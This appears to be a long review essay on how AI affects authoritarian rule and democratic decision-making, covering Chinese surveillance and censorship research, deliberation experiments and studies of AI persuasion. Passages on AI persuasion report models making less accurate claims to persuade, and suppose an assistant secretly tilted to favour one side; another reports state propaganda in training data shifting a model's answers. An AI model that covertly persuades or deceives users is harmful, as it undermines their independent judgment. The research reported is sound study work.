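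Martínez compared reported growth with the change in night-time light between 1992 and 2013. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. He estimated that autocracies exaggerate their annual growth by about 35%. At that rate, an autocracy whose economy grows by 4% a year would report 5.4%, and after ten years its economy would look 14% larger than it is.

Heavy industry, for instance, could give an autocracy more economic growth relative to its night-time lighting even if its figures were honest. Martínez therefore checked whether the gap depended on a government's reasons to lie. Very poor countries have little reason to exaggerate their income while they qualify for cheap loans and grants from the World Bank. The gap appeared only after countries had become too rich to qualify. It was also larger in the parts of the national accounts that outsiders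 find hardest to check.

This is good evidence that autocracies publish false figures, but it can't show whether the ruler believes them. He may have ordered the exaggeration and know the true figures, or local officials may have deceived him. Li Keqiang, later China's prime minister, reportedly told the American ambassador in 2007 that he didn't trust his own province's growth figures and looked at electricity use, rail freight and bank loans instead. A ruler can use satellites and AI in the same way, so false economic statistics are among the easier parts of the information problem for him to solve.

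The result also affects the research on democracy and growth. If a country exaggerates its growth as a dictatorship and stops exaggerating when it becomes a democracy, its official figures will make democracy look worse for the economy than it is. The true benefit may therefore be larger than 20%.

### A decline that began before generative AI

The most widely used count of democracies comes from the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which combines the judgments of thousands of scholars and other experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with about 74% of people living in autocracies. Some countries are so close to the dividing line that the number of democracies could be from 74 to 95, so autocracies may not outnumber democracies.

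The decline is clearer than the exact count. V-Dem also scores each country from 0 to 1 on liberal democracy, which requires free elections as well as courts and a parliament that can restrain the government.

| Measure | Peak | Position in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, weighted by size of economy | 2000 | More than 36% below the peak |
| Average score, weighted by population | 2003 | 30% below the peak |
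| Number of liberal democracies | 45 in 2009 | 31 |
| Average score, each country counted equally | 2012 | 10% below the peak |
| Number of democracies of all kinds | 95 in 2016 | 87 |

The weighted averages have fallen further because democracy has declined in some very large countries. Our World in Data calculates from the same source that the number of people living in democracies fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India alone has 1.4 billion people. *Global Challenges to Democracy* notes that some scholars think democracy has only stopped advancing, rather than generally declined. Expert scores can also reflect the experts' mood.

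OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, six years after the latest of these peaks, so generative AI can't have started the declines. V-Dem had already classed India as an autocracy by 2021. Older technology, such as social media feeds or face recognition, could have been responsible, but the dates don't show that it was.

Generative AI could still have sped up the decline since 2022, but V-Dem's totals can't show whether it did, because too much else happened in the same years. The number of closed autocracies, which don't hold even nominally competitive elections for their leaders, rose from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025. One of them is Burkina Faso, where soldiers seized power in two conventional coups in 2022. V-Dem attributes the sharp fall in the United States in 2025 to the concentration of power in the presidency, and American elections scored about as well as before.

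A proper test would compare countries that adopted the same AI tools at different times, and check whether each country departed from its earlier trend after adopting them. Even then, governments that are already becoming more repressive are probably the most eager to buy AI for surveillance. Researchers who ignored this would mistake repression that a government had already planned for an effect of the software.

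## AI in use by authoritarian governments

Chinese police forces bought the same AI tools at different times, so researchers can compare what happened afterwards. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether face recognition software helped local police prevent unrest in China's prefectures, the administrative districts below provinces.

Beraja and colleagues collected nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and picked out those that went to China's 7,837 makers of face recognition AI. Police and other security agencies signed about 28,000 of these. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people. To measure unrest, the researchers used news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020.

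### Protests and thunderstorms

Police bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation. This makes the software's effect on unrest hard to measure, because places with the most AI also tend to have the most unrest, and a simple comparison might suggest that face recognition causes protests.

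Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which the police cannot control. On days with unrest somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain help to predict whether unrest also breaks out in a particular prefecture. The same protest-friendly weather led to less unrest where the police had already bought more AI. An increase of one standard deviation in AI reduced the effect of the weather by a quarter. The same increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

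AI bought by hospitals, schools and state-owned banks did not have this effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run local governments buying more technology. But the police chose where to buy, and if they also recruited more informants in those places, the estimated effect of the software would include the effect of the informants. The margin of error on the main estimate also just reaches zero, although the evidence is stronger after adjusting for differences in population.

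A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is some of the most direct evidence that AI reduces a ruler's need for people. It reduced that need only partly, because people still had to read the software's output and make arrests.

Within two years of a first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a software company had released about ten more products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers, and the company was three times as likely to start exporting. The state bought the companies' products and may also have supplied enormous numbers of facial images, which companies can't easily get elsewhere. The growth in this industry contrasts with the common view that dictatorships discourage inventors, who fear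 that the state will take what they build. The finding may not extend to industries that have no use for police data.

Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that public dissent has continued to rise, according to the China Dissent Monitor, which counts protests. This is compatible with Beraja and colleagues' findings, because AI can prevent some protests while the total still rises. For example, if unpaid wages and demolished homes would have raised the number of protests from 100 to 150, but AI kept it to 120, then AI prevented 30 protests. The monitor also began only in 2022, when the police already had a great deal of face recognition, so it has no data from before the technology was widespread.

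### Censorship and its missing examples

Chinese platforms use AI to censor because people can't read everything that a billion users write. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes what happened in September 2025 after a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. A WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality. The message vanished from the sender's phone, and the colleague never received it. But posts about "150 years old" had multiplied on Chinese platforms before the censors suppressed them.

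The political scientist Eddie Yang thinks that censorship makes AI worse at detecting forbidden opinions. The software learns from examples of those opinions, and people who fear punishment stop posting them. Suppose 500 villagers complain online about a polluted river, each in their own words. After a few arrests, five still complain openly and the others write about "the colour of the tea". Software trained on the five open complaints will recognise the words "polluted river" but miss the remarks about tea. If the river then poisons somebody and all 500 write what they think, most will use words the software has never seen, so it may miss their complaints too.

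*The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, by Yang, reports that the more censorship there had already been, the less accurate the AI became. Yang tested this with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and a model that a Chinese social media company used to score posts for political sensitivity, according to Farrell (2023) in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*. Accuracy fell further in political crises, when people revealed opinions they had been hiding. Adding more censored posts hardly helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where the writers faced no Chinese censor, improved accuracy significantly.

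This bias gives AI the same information problem that autocracies have, and it gives dictatorships a reason to value free speech abroad as a source of data. Experts disagree about how far foreign data can solve the problem. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, says it doesn't make up for the bias, partly because people inside China use puns and codes that exiles don't. He advises Chinese writers on foreign platforms to write plainly so that they don't teach the codes to the censors.

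The experiment probably understates what censors can do now. Yang had described his results by the summer of 2023, and today's large language models learn from huge amounts of uncensored text before anyone adapts them for censorship. TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset for training such a model. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at Berkeley, told TechCrunch that the dataset was clear evidence that the government or its affiliates want to use language models for repression. A good language model can often work out a new pun from the sentences around it, although Law writes that AI can't censor ideas it has never read.

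A government can also miss a joke without coming close to losing power. One reader replied to Farrell that the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 with the help of local officials' reports and informants who listen to their neighbours, so it may not need very good data on public opinion. Yang's result shows that repression makes a particular tool less accurate, but no experiment has shown how much accuracy the party needs.

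### Models that repeat the official story

Censored text also ends up in AI that people use in democracies. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts (2023) describe how data from free countries improves AI used for repression, while propaganda influences AI in free countries.

A team that included both of them later tested the second half of this claim in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The team gave further training to Llama 2 13B, an open model from the American company Meta that had been trained on almost no Chinese state media. Fortune (2026) reports that after only 6,400 examples of state-scripted news, the model's answers were more favorable to Beijing than the original's nearly 80% of the time. China was described as an autocracy in the original model's answers, but as democratic in the retrained model's answers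 after 64,000 examples.

Because the companies keep their training processes private, the researchers couldn't retrain ChatGPT or Claude. They instead asked both systems the same questions in Chinese and English. Both gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese, according to Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*. Some of that gap could come from Chinese-language writing by Chinese people who sincerely approve of their government, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the retraining. But the retraining used a small, old model and a high concentration of propaganda, which may exaggerate the effect on a model trained on almost every kind of text.

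Chinese companies also control their models' answers directly. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* found that R1-0528, a version of DeepSeek's R1 model, was the most strictly controlled model the company had released up to then, and that it answered sensitive questions with stock official phrases. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) reports that Weibo has built DeepSeek into its service, where it gives users the official account of some topics they search for.

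DeepSeek remained internationally competitive despite censorship. A model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen can still write good computer code, so political control doesn't necessarily make a country's AI bad at everything.

### Ten opponents among a million people

A government that uses AI to find opponents has to decide how suspicious a person must seem before the police act. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". A low threshold leads the police to accuse many innocent people, who may become angry, while a high one leads them to miss real opponents.

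The problem is worse because opponents are rare. Suppose a city of a million people has ten real opponents, and the system classifies both opponents and innocent people correctly 99% of the time. It flags about ten opponents and about 10,000 innocent people.

| Accuracy in both directions | Opponents flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
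| 99% | About 10 | About 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99.9% | About 10 | About 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 99.999% | About 10 | About 10 | 1 in 2 |

Better AI can reduce both kinds of error at once. Accuracy is one of the numbers in the calculation, and the table shows that false accusations nearly disappear if it improves enough. Anastasopoulos and Lian's conclusion that "No amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events" is therefore wrong as a statement about arithmetic.

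It is harder to say whether any system could reach 99.999%. One way would be to check people more than once. The police could have a second AI read a year of messages from each of the 10,010 people, which would once have taken an officer days per person. If the second AI is also 99% accurate and makes different mistakes from the first, about ten opponents and 100 innocent people would remain flagged, and a third check would leave about one innocent person. But if every check treats an interest in encryption as suspicious, they will all flag the same harmless engineers.

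Anastasopoulos and Lian have two other, stronger reasons for thinking that the dilemma will last. The first is that people change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for. Opponents can leave their phones at home, though this helps less if hardly anyone else does. The second is that officials distort the data to please their superiors. Local officials can suppress alerts when Beijing wants calm and inflate them when it wants vigilance, although they have less influence over a camera that sends data directly to the capital.

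A more basic limit is that some people, as in Kuran's example, wait for others to protest first. A woman who would join a crowd of 10,000 but not a crowd of ten may have no plan to protest until the larger crowd forms, so even a very accurate system couldn't detect one beforehand. AI should therefore be much better at finding organisers than at predicting uprisings.

The dilemma is also much milder when the police already have a list of past protesters. The Moscow metro's face recognition system, Sfera, lets passengers pay by showing their faces. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), by 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Many past protesters also said that the police arrested them ahead of big holidays, before any new protest. Suppose the list has 1,000 names, and 100 of those people intend to protest again.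 The same 99% accurate system would flag 99 of the 100 and only nine of the other 900.

### When a ruler minds false accusations

How much ten thousand false accusations harm a ruler depends on what happens to the people accused. If they only get a secret note in their files, nobody is annoyed. If officers visit them all at home, the visits take up police time and the neighbours notice. If the police arrest harmless people at random, obeying the law no longer keeps anyone safe, so people have less reason to obey.

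How much a government worries about locking up innocent people also depends on who they are. A government that needs the goodwill of Shanghai's middle class will worry about detaining its members by mistake, but it may not worry at all about a minority that the majority distrusts. In Xinjiang, in western China, the police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to combine data on the mainly Muslim Uyghur population. In one week of June 2017, the platform listed 24,412 "suspicious" people in the south of the region. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and detained another 706, according to a police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019.

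A list that long makes little sense if the aim is to find ten opponents. But rulers who want to frighten or re-educate a whole people may not count the innocent people on it as mistakes. In 1937 Stalin gave his regional police chiefs quotas for arrests, and they produced false accusations without computers. The calibration dilemma therefore restrains a ruler mainly when he wants ordinary people's cooperation and they can harm his rule by withdrawing it.

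### Red codes and blank paper

China's health codes show how such anger can build up. During the pandemic, an app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and a red code could confine them to their home. Some people had to quarantine without a clear explanation or any practical way to appeal.

Local officials also used the health codes to try to stop a protest. In 2022 several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' savings, and depositors who tried to travel there to protest found that their codes had turned red. Investigators in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, later found that officials had turned the codes of 1,317 depositors red, and punished five officials. The depositors couldn't vote anyone out, but their complaints spread widely enough to force a correction.

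In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against the Covid lockdowns. On 7 December, the government announced a sweeping relaxation of the restrictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern "threshold whiplash", in which a government enforces its rules too strictly, provokes a backlash and suddenly relaxes them.

The case supports only part of their argument. The codes were designed to apply pandemic rules, not to predict who would rebel. People would have hated being locked in their flats even if every code had been right. The economy and a milder variant of the virus also gave the government reasons to change course. The same surveillance was more useful to the police afterwards. They couldn't stop crowds from gathering, but the authorities later detained or pressured some of the participants.

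### Iran's cameras and its gunmen

Iran's government installed AI cameras after the 2022 protests to detect women who didn't cover their hair. Many women still went out uncovered. In January 2026, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, millions of people joined the country's largest protests since 1979, in all 31 provinces. The regime survived by shooting people and bringing in foreign Shia militias. Anastasopoulos and Lian say more than 30,000 people may have died.

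The cameras were meant to enforce a dress code, so their failure to prevent an uprising is weak evidence about whether better systems could prevent one. The regime stayed in power because enough armed men obeyed orders to fire. Foreign fighters have fewer relatives in an Iranian crowd, which makes them useful to a ruler for the same reason as Amodei's drone operators.

In his October 2026 article on enforcement, Lian expects AI surveillance to raise autocrats' costs in ways they don't foresee. One such cost is police time. In the example of the city of a million, the new system gives the police a list of 10,010 people, much longer than the one they had before. If two officers need half a day to visit each person, the visits take 10,010 officer-days, which would occupy a force of 500 full-time for four weeks.

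A computer can punish people by turning a health code red, blocking a train ticket or freezing a bank account, without any officer having to face them. The depositors in Henan had trouble travelling because so much of Chinese life depended on one app. Automated penalties work better on people who are trying to live normally than on those who have already decided to protest in the street. A government still needs people to clear a street, at least until it has machines that can do it. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* expects AI to automate violence as well as surveillance. If that happens, Iran's rulers may not need foreign militias the next time they suppress protests.

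### The officials who switched it off

A ruler's own officials can also refuse to cooperate. From 2012, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's anti-corruption bodies tested Zero Trust, a system that compared records from more than 150 government databases to find corrupt officials. It could detect, for example, when an official's relative bought a house the family couldn't afford. The South China Morning Post reported in February 2019 that the system had caught 8,721 officials, most of whom kept their jobs. But only 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country, had tried it, and several of them had switched it off because officials were uncomfortable with it.

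Xi's anti-corruption campaign punished more than a million officials in those years, so he was willing to investigate them. But human investigators can decide whom to leave alone, whereas software that checks everyone might expose the ruler's allies as readily as his enemies. The officials it checks also control the databases it needs, so an autocrat who hopes that AI will free him from the trade-off between loyalty and competence first has to get the data from them.

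The United Arab Emirates wants AI to do officials' work as well as check it. It plans to give half of its federal government's operations to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. In April 2025 its cabinet approved an office that would use AI to help write and update laws, and said this could make lawmaking up to 70% faster. Two months later, Dubai's ruler announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026.

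These announcements state the government's intentions, but not how often ministers reject the AI's advice or who is accountable for its mistakes. "Half of operations" is also a vague target. If agents renewed a million driving licences and people decided a million other cases, the government could say it had reached its goal, even though people might still be making all the difficult decisions. A better measure would be the number of refusals, fines and deportations that no official had examined.

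The United Arab Emirates is an unusual test of whether AI lets rulers stop needing their people. Only about a tenth of residents are citizens, and many of them work for the state, which is one of the ways the ruling families share oil money. AI can do clerical work, but the rulers may still want to keep citizen clerks on the payroll so that they stay loyal. Cutting the jobs of foreign staff would carry much less political risk, because foreigners who lose their jobs usually have to leave the country.

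### From Amsterdam to Xinjiang

The tools that autocrats use often resemble tools that elected governments have bought. Sania and colleagues followed six systems from the first idea to daily use. They expected democracies and dictatorships to differ in the features that help authoritarian practices, but found many of the same features in both.

| System | Where and for what | What Sania and colleagues report |
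|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States, reading number plates | Police must record why they search the data, but often give vague reasons |
| Face recognition vans | United Kingdom, finding suspects | Officers have wide discretion, and procedures vary |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam, detecting welfare fraud | Tests wrongly flagged more non-Dutch applicants |
| Lavender | Gaza, choosing military targets for Israel | A 10% error rate, and analysts who spent 20 seconds on a check |
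| IJOP | Xinjiang, policing | Simple rules, not AI predictions, decided whom to detain |
| Sfera | Moscow, metro payments | The police used it against protesters, and the law on biometric data exempts them |

Several of these systems combine data that governments collected for other purposes. Human checks on them are often weak. An analyst who approves a target in 20 seconds provides little oversight under any kind of government.

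A state can also monitor people through cameras it doesn't own. Businesses and residents' associations buy Flock Safety cameras and own the data, then share it with the police through informal agreements, some of which bypass state laws. Sania and colleagues think such scattered systems may be harder to stop than centralised ones because nobody is clearly responsible for them.

The study doesn't show that AI is equally dangerous under every government. Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable repression and left those that restrain it for later work. They also picked systems for surveillance, policing or information control that had enough public documents in English, so the six systems can't represent government AI in general.

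Their results nevertheless give modest support to the theory that open societies correct errors better, since the one clear correction happened in a democracy. Amsterdam is the only one of the six governments known to have formally shut its system down, which it did after a series of bias audits. Outside experts had evaluated only the Amsterdam and British systems. Lavender may no longer be in use, but nobody has confirmed it. The other four systems are expanding. But two of those four are in democracies, where they are growing despite the criticism. And people in Gaza can't vote in Israeli elections, so Israel's democracy gave them little protection from Lavender.

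Carrozza and colleagues expect AI to do the most harm in countries between democracy and dictatorship. China built its surveillance over decades on a dense network of party officials and neighbourhood committees. A government without such a network can now buy much of the technology ready-made. They mention Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia among the interested governments. If they are right, evidence from China, where the party was already in firm control, may understate what the same technology could do elsewhere.

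### What outsiders can't see

Nearly everything outsiders know about these systems comes from leaks, purchase records, victims' accounts and official boasts. Nobody has published the results of IJOP's trials. Outsiders tend to hear about a system when it fails in public, as the health codes did in Henan, so the known cases may make surveillance look clumsier than it is.

When officials boast that AI sees everything, people who believe them censor themselves even if no one is watching. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this a "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know if a guard is looking. A regime may therefore get much of the benefit of surveillance from cameras that don't work, at least until people see them fail. Companies that sell surveillance software have their own reasons to exaggerate, and foreign critics who describe such systems as all-powerful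 help to spread the same belief.

When surveillance works best, nobody dares to organise a protest, so newspapers have nothing to report. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to estimate some of these prevented protests, but only for local unrest and face recognition. Nobody has a similar method for national uprisings, which are too rare to compare. If cameras prevented nine uprisings and failed to prevent a tenth, historians would have a record only of the tenth.

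All these systems are also far less capable than powerful AI. Face recognition matches pictures, and the health codes and IJOP followed fairly simple rules. Censorship systems still send difficult cases to people. In the exported Chinese systems that Law describes from leaked documents, human analysts review the AI's alerts and adjust its sensitivity. Much of the protection people now have comes from the fact that no police force can carefully read a million people's messages. Powerful AI could read them all and investigate every suspicious one, long before any government has robots to replace the officers who make arrests.

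## Experiments, surveys and trials of AI in democratic decisions

Researchers who study AI in democracies can randomly assign volunteers to an AI system, survey whole populations and read the reports of public inquiries, so they don't have to wait for leaks. Their work helps to show whether people who use AI for political decisions still judge for themselves.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known experiment on group decisions is Google DeepMind's test of an AI mediator with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). The researchers called the mediator the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would agree if they could debate under ideal conditions.

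A group of about five people considers a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system counts these predicted rankings like ballots in an election.
3. The members rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
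4. The system revises the statement, and the members rank the new versions.

The members have the final vote, but only on drafts that the AI has already shortlisted.

To compare the AI with people, the researchers made one member of each of 75 groups a mediator and promised a bonus for popular statements. Members preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were briefly trained amateurs, so a professional might have done better. The AI also wrote longer statements, but members still agreed with them more after the researchers accounted for length.

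Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of members on each side, so a group that splits four to one has a gap of 60 points. After the discussions, the average gap was about eight points wider, and in the first set of groups the proportion that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Another 372 people read each other's opinions without a mediator, and their groups didn't converge. But groups also converged when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the procedure may explain more of the convergence than the AI does.

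The system's first drafts gave the opinions of dissenting minorities a weight of 29%, equal to their average share of the groups. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 36%.

Only 200 of the participants were a representative sample of the British population. They met online for three one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit didn't change. Real citizens' assemblies can take months and hear from experts, but these participants heard none. The AI also couldn't check their facts, so a group that started with a false belief could have agreed on a statement that repeated it.

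### Feeling heard

A later experiment, also led by Google DeepMind, did not find the same gain in agreement. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) ran two studies in which 879 people, in groups of three, divided $7,200 in real donations among charities. An AI facilitator joined some of the five-minute live text chats. In the larger study, with 675 people, groups with a facilitator agreed no more than groups without one.

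The experiment wasn't a strict replication, because the Habermas Machine gives people time to write in private and lets them vote on drafts. But it raised another problem, because the facilitators shifted the share that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points. If a city used such a system to divide £100 million among three services, a shift of that size would move £5.5 million. The researchers found these shifts in an exploratory analysis of several charities, so some of the largest may be due to chance.

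Participants preferred having the AI there, mainly because they thought it made the discussion more inclusive. But neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed that people took part more equally.

A small trial in local government found a similar difference between feeling heard and having influence. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes VoicesView, a tool that summarises residents' comments at council meetings and links each summary to the original comments. After 72 people in Ann Arbor and Seattle tried it, the share who felt that their own voice was heard in local government rose from 28% to 46%, or from about 20 people to 33. Participants were no more likely to think that public comments influence the council. This seems sensible, since the tool made the comments easier to read but gave nobody any power over the council.

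Critics of the Habermas Machine object to its goal as well as its results. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a system designed to maximise agreement may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas didn't think a debate should be organised around reaching consensus. A trade union and an employer may both accept a vague sentence about "fair pay" and still disagree about the wage. Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement as a fair account of their disagreement.

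*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that language models' summaries of public debates tend to under-represent minority views. The Habermas Machine may avoid this because it gives every member an equal simulated vote and then invites criticism. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the machine's designers can change how it counts the votes, for instance to give minorities more weight. That makes the system adaptable, but it also gives whoever chooses the counting rule some power over the result, so the public would need to know which rule is used.

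Some people may stay away from such discussions. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) warns that certain groups are much less willing to accept AI mediation. If people who distrust AI don't take part, those who do will agree more easily but represent the country less well.

### AI against debating champions

Political campaigns would use AI to win people over, unlike an AI mediator, which is supposed to be neutral. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of AI persuasion in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

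Personalising arguments added less than half a point to their effect, although many people fear that AI will use personal data to find each voter's weak spot. Telling models to supply facts and evidence made more difference. Those models shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Extra training also helped. A small open model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9 when a second model picked the most persuasive of its draft replies. This made it at least as persuasive as one version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, so a campaign may not need the most advanced AI. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

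In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people who had practised persuasion and could win up to £1,000 for persuading well. The control group talked with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
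| Best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Debaters received about eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In a separate test, people could donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by 21.3p and canvassers raised it by 6.6p.

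The AI's main advantage seems to be volume. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment survey, 57% of Californians were very concerned about deepfakes and other AI-generated content in elections, but these experiments changed people's minds without any faked pictures or voices.

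### From a paid conversation to an election

A shift of 12.9 points is an average movement on a scale of agreement, not the share of people who changed sides, and much of it soon disappears. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the later study's participants in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Neither the human persuaders' effect nor any effect on donations was still detectable.

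Suppose that 10 million people vote, that a campaign gets 500,000 of them to talk with its AI, and that each point of movement wins one more vote per hundred people. If the conversations happen just before election day, the campaign takes 64,500 votes from its opponent, which changes the margin by 129,000 votes, or about 1.3 percentage points. If they happen ten months earlier, the margin changes by only 19,000 votes, or about 0.2 points.

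Even these figures are probably too high. A voter can change her mind about rail fares and still support the same party. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues found that talking with AI shifted American voters' choice of candidate by only a few points before the 2024 presidential election, although the effects in Canada and Poland were larger. The British studies also paid participants, and most voters wouldn't spend 14 minutes typing to a campaign's chatbot. The other side could have a chatbot as well.

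But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week for other reasons. A company that secretly made its assistant favour one side wouldn't have to find an audience, and it could repeat the message for years. Nobody has measured whether the persuasive effect grows over repeated conversations. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how persuasive AI can be than of whether it has changed an election. They also give a stronger reason to watch the owners of popular assistants than the makers of campaign chatbots.

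Whether this kind of persuasion displaces people's judgment depends on the accuracy of the AI's claims. A voter who changes her mind after an AI tells her the true cost of a policy has used her judgment. If the AI invented the cost, she reasoned the same way, but the AI's owner has in effect chosen her conclusion.

### Do officials catch the machine's mistakes?

An official who reviews AI advice can follow it too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, people monitoring a simulated cockpit without a computer's help responded to 97% of important events. People with a computer that usually warned them responded to only 59% of the events it missed. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concluded from many such studies that people, including experts, check less when they have an automated aid,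 and that human oversight is therefore unlikely to protect the public from faulty algorithms.

Studies of people doing their real jobs are less discouraging. A child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used software to score how much danger a child might be in. A technical fault gave some families the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that the call workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. The workers had talked to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had other information to judge the score by.

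Officials may also ignore good advice or gain nothing from it. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers decided at random whether a judge would see a computer's risk assessment before setting bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the assessment didn't make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the scoring tool or a language model would have made them worse. The trial tested one fairly simple tool in one county, but the result is a reason not to assume that software already decides better than officials.

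People can also be selective about which advice they follow. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which Green and Chen gave people a criminal defendant's file with or without a risk score. Their 2019 paper reported that the scores led participants to raise their risk estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones. People could therefore make unfair decisions even with a fair scoring tool.

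The best evidence on civil servants comes from the Netherlands. For *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in which people received advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants didn't follow the algorithm more readily than the expert. In the second experiment, 904 members of the public were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. This bias didn't appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place soon after the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal had drawn wide press coverage to discrimination by algorithms, so the civil servants may have been unusually careful. If so, public scandal can improve oversight, although nobody knows how long the improvement lasts.

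Armies have the strongest reasons to automate quickly, but *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) notes that there is little research on how soldiers respond to AI advice. Most experiments also test a simple case, in which the computer makes one recommendation and a person accepts or rejects it. But an AI agent that reads a thousand documents, writes to a contractor and drafts a decision makes many small choices before anyone reviews its work. A reviewer who sees only the draft might approve it without knowing that the agent left out the most important document.

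### Would people let AI govern?

Surveys differ widely on how many people would let AI make political decisions. IE University in Spain asked Europeans in 2019 whether they would let AI make important decisions about running their country, and 25% were in favour. In 2021 it asked whether they would reduce the number of members of parliament and give the seats to an algorithm, and 51% said yes. The two surveys covered different countries. The second question also combined two proposals, and having fewer politicians is a popular idea by itself.

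The non-profit Collective Intelligence Project runs a series of surveys about AI called the Global Dialogues, each with around a thousand people from more than 60 countries. In 2025, participants expressed more trust in AI chatbots than in their elected representatives. They also expressed more trust in the chatbots than in the companies that make them, even though those companies decide how the chatbots behave.

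Such a comparison measures opinions of politicians as much as opinions of AI. If 15% of people trust their representatives and 30% trust a chatbot, twice as many people trust the chatbot, but most trust neither. People may also mean different kinds of trust, since someone who trusts a chatbot to explain a rash doesn't necessarily trust it to set taxes. The project recruits participants online, so its sample probably includes more people who like technology than a random sample would.

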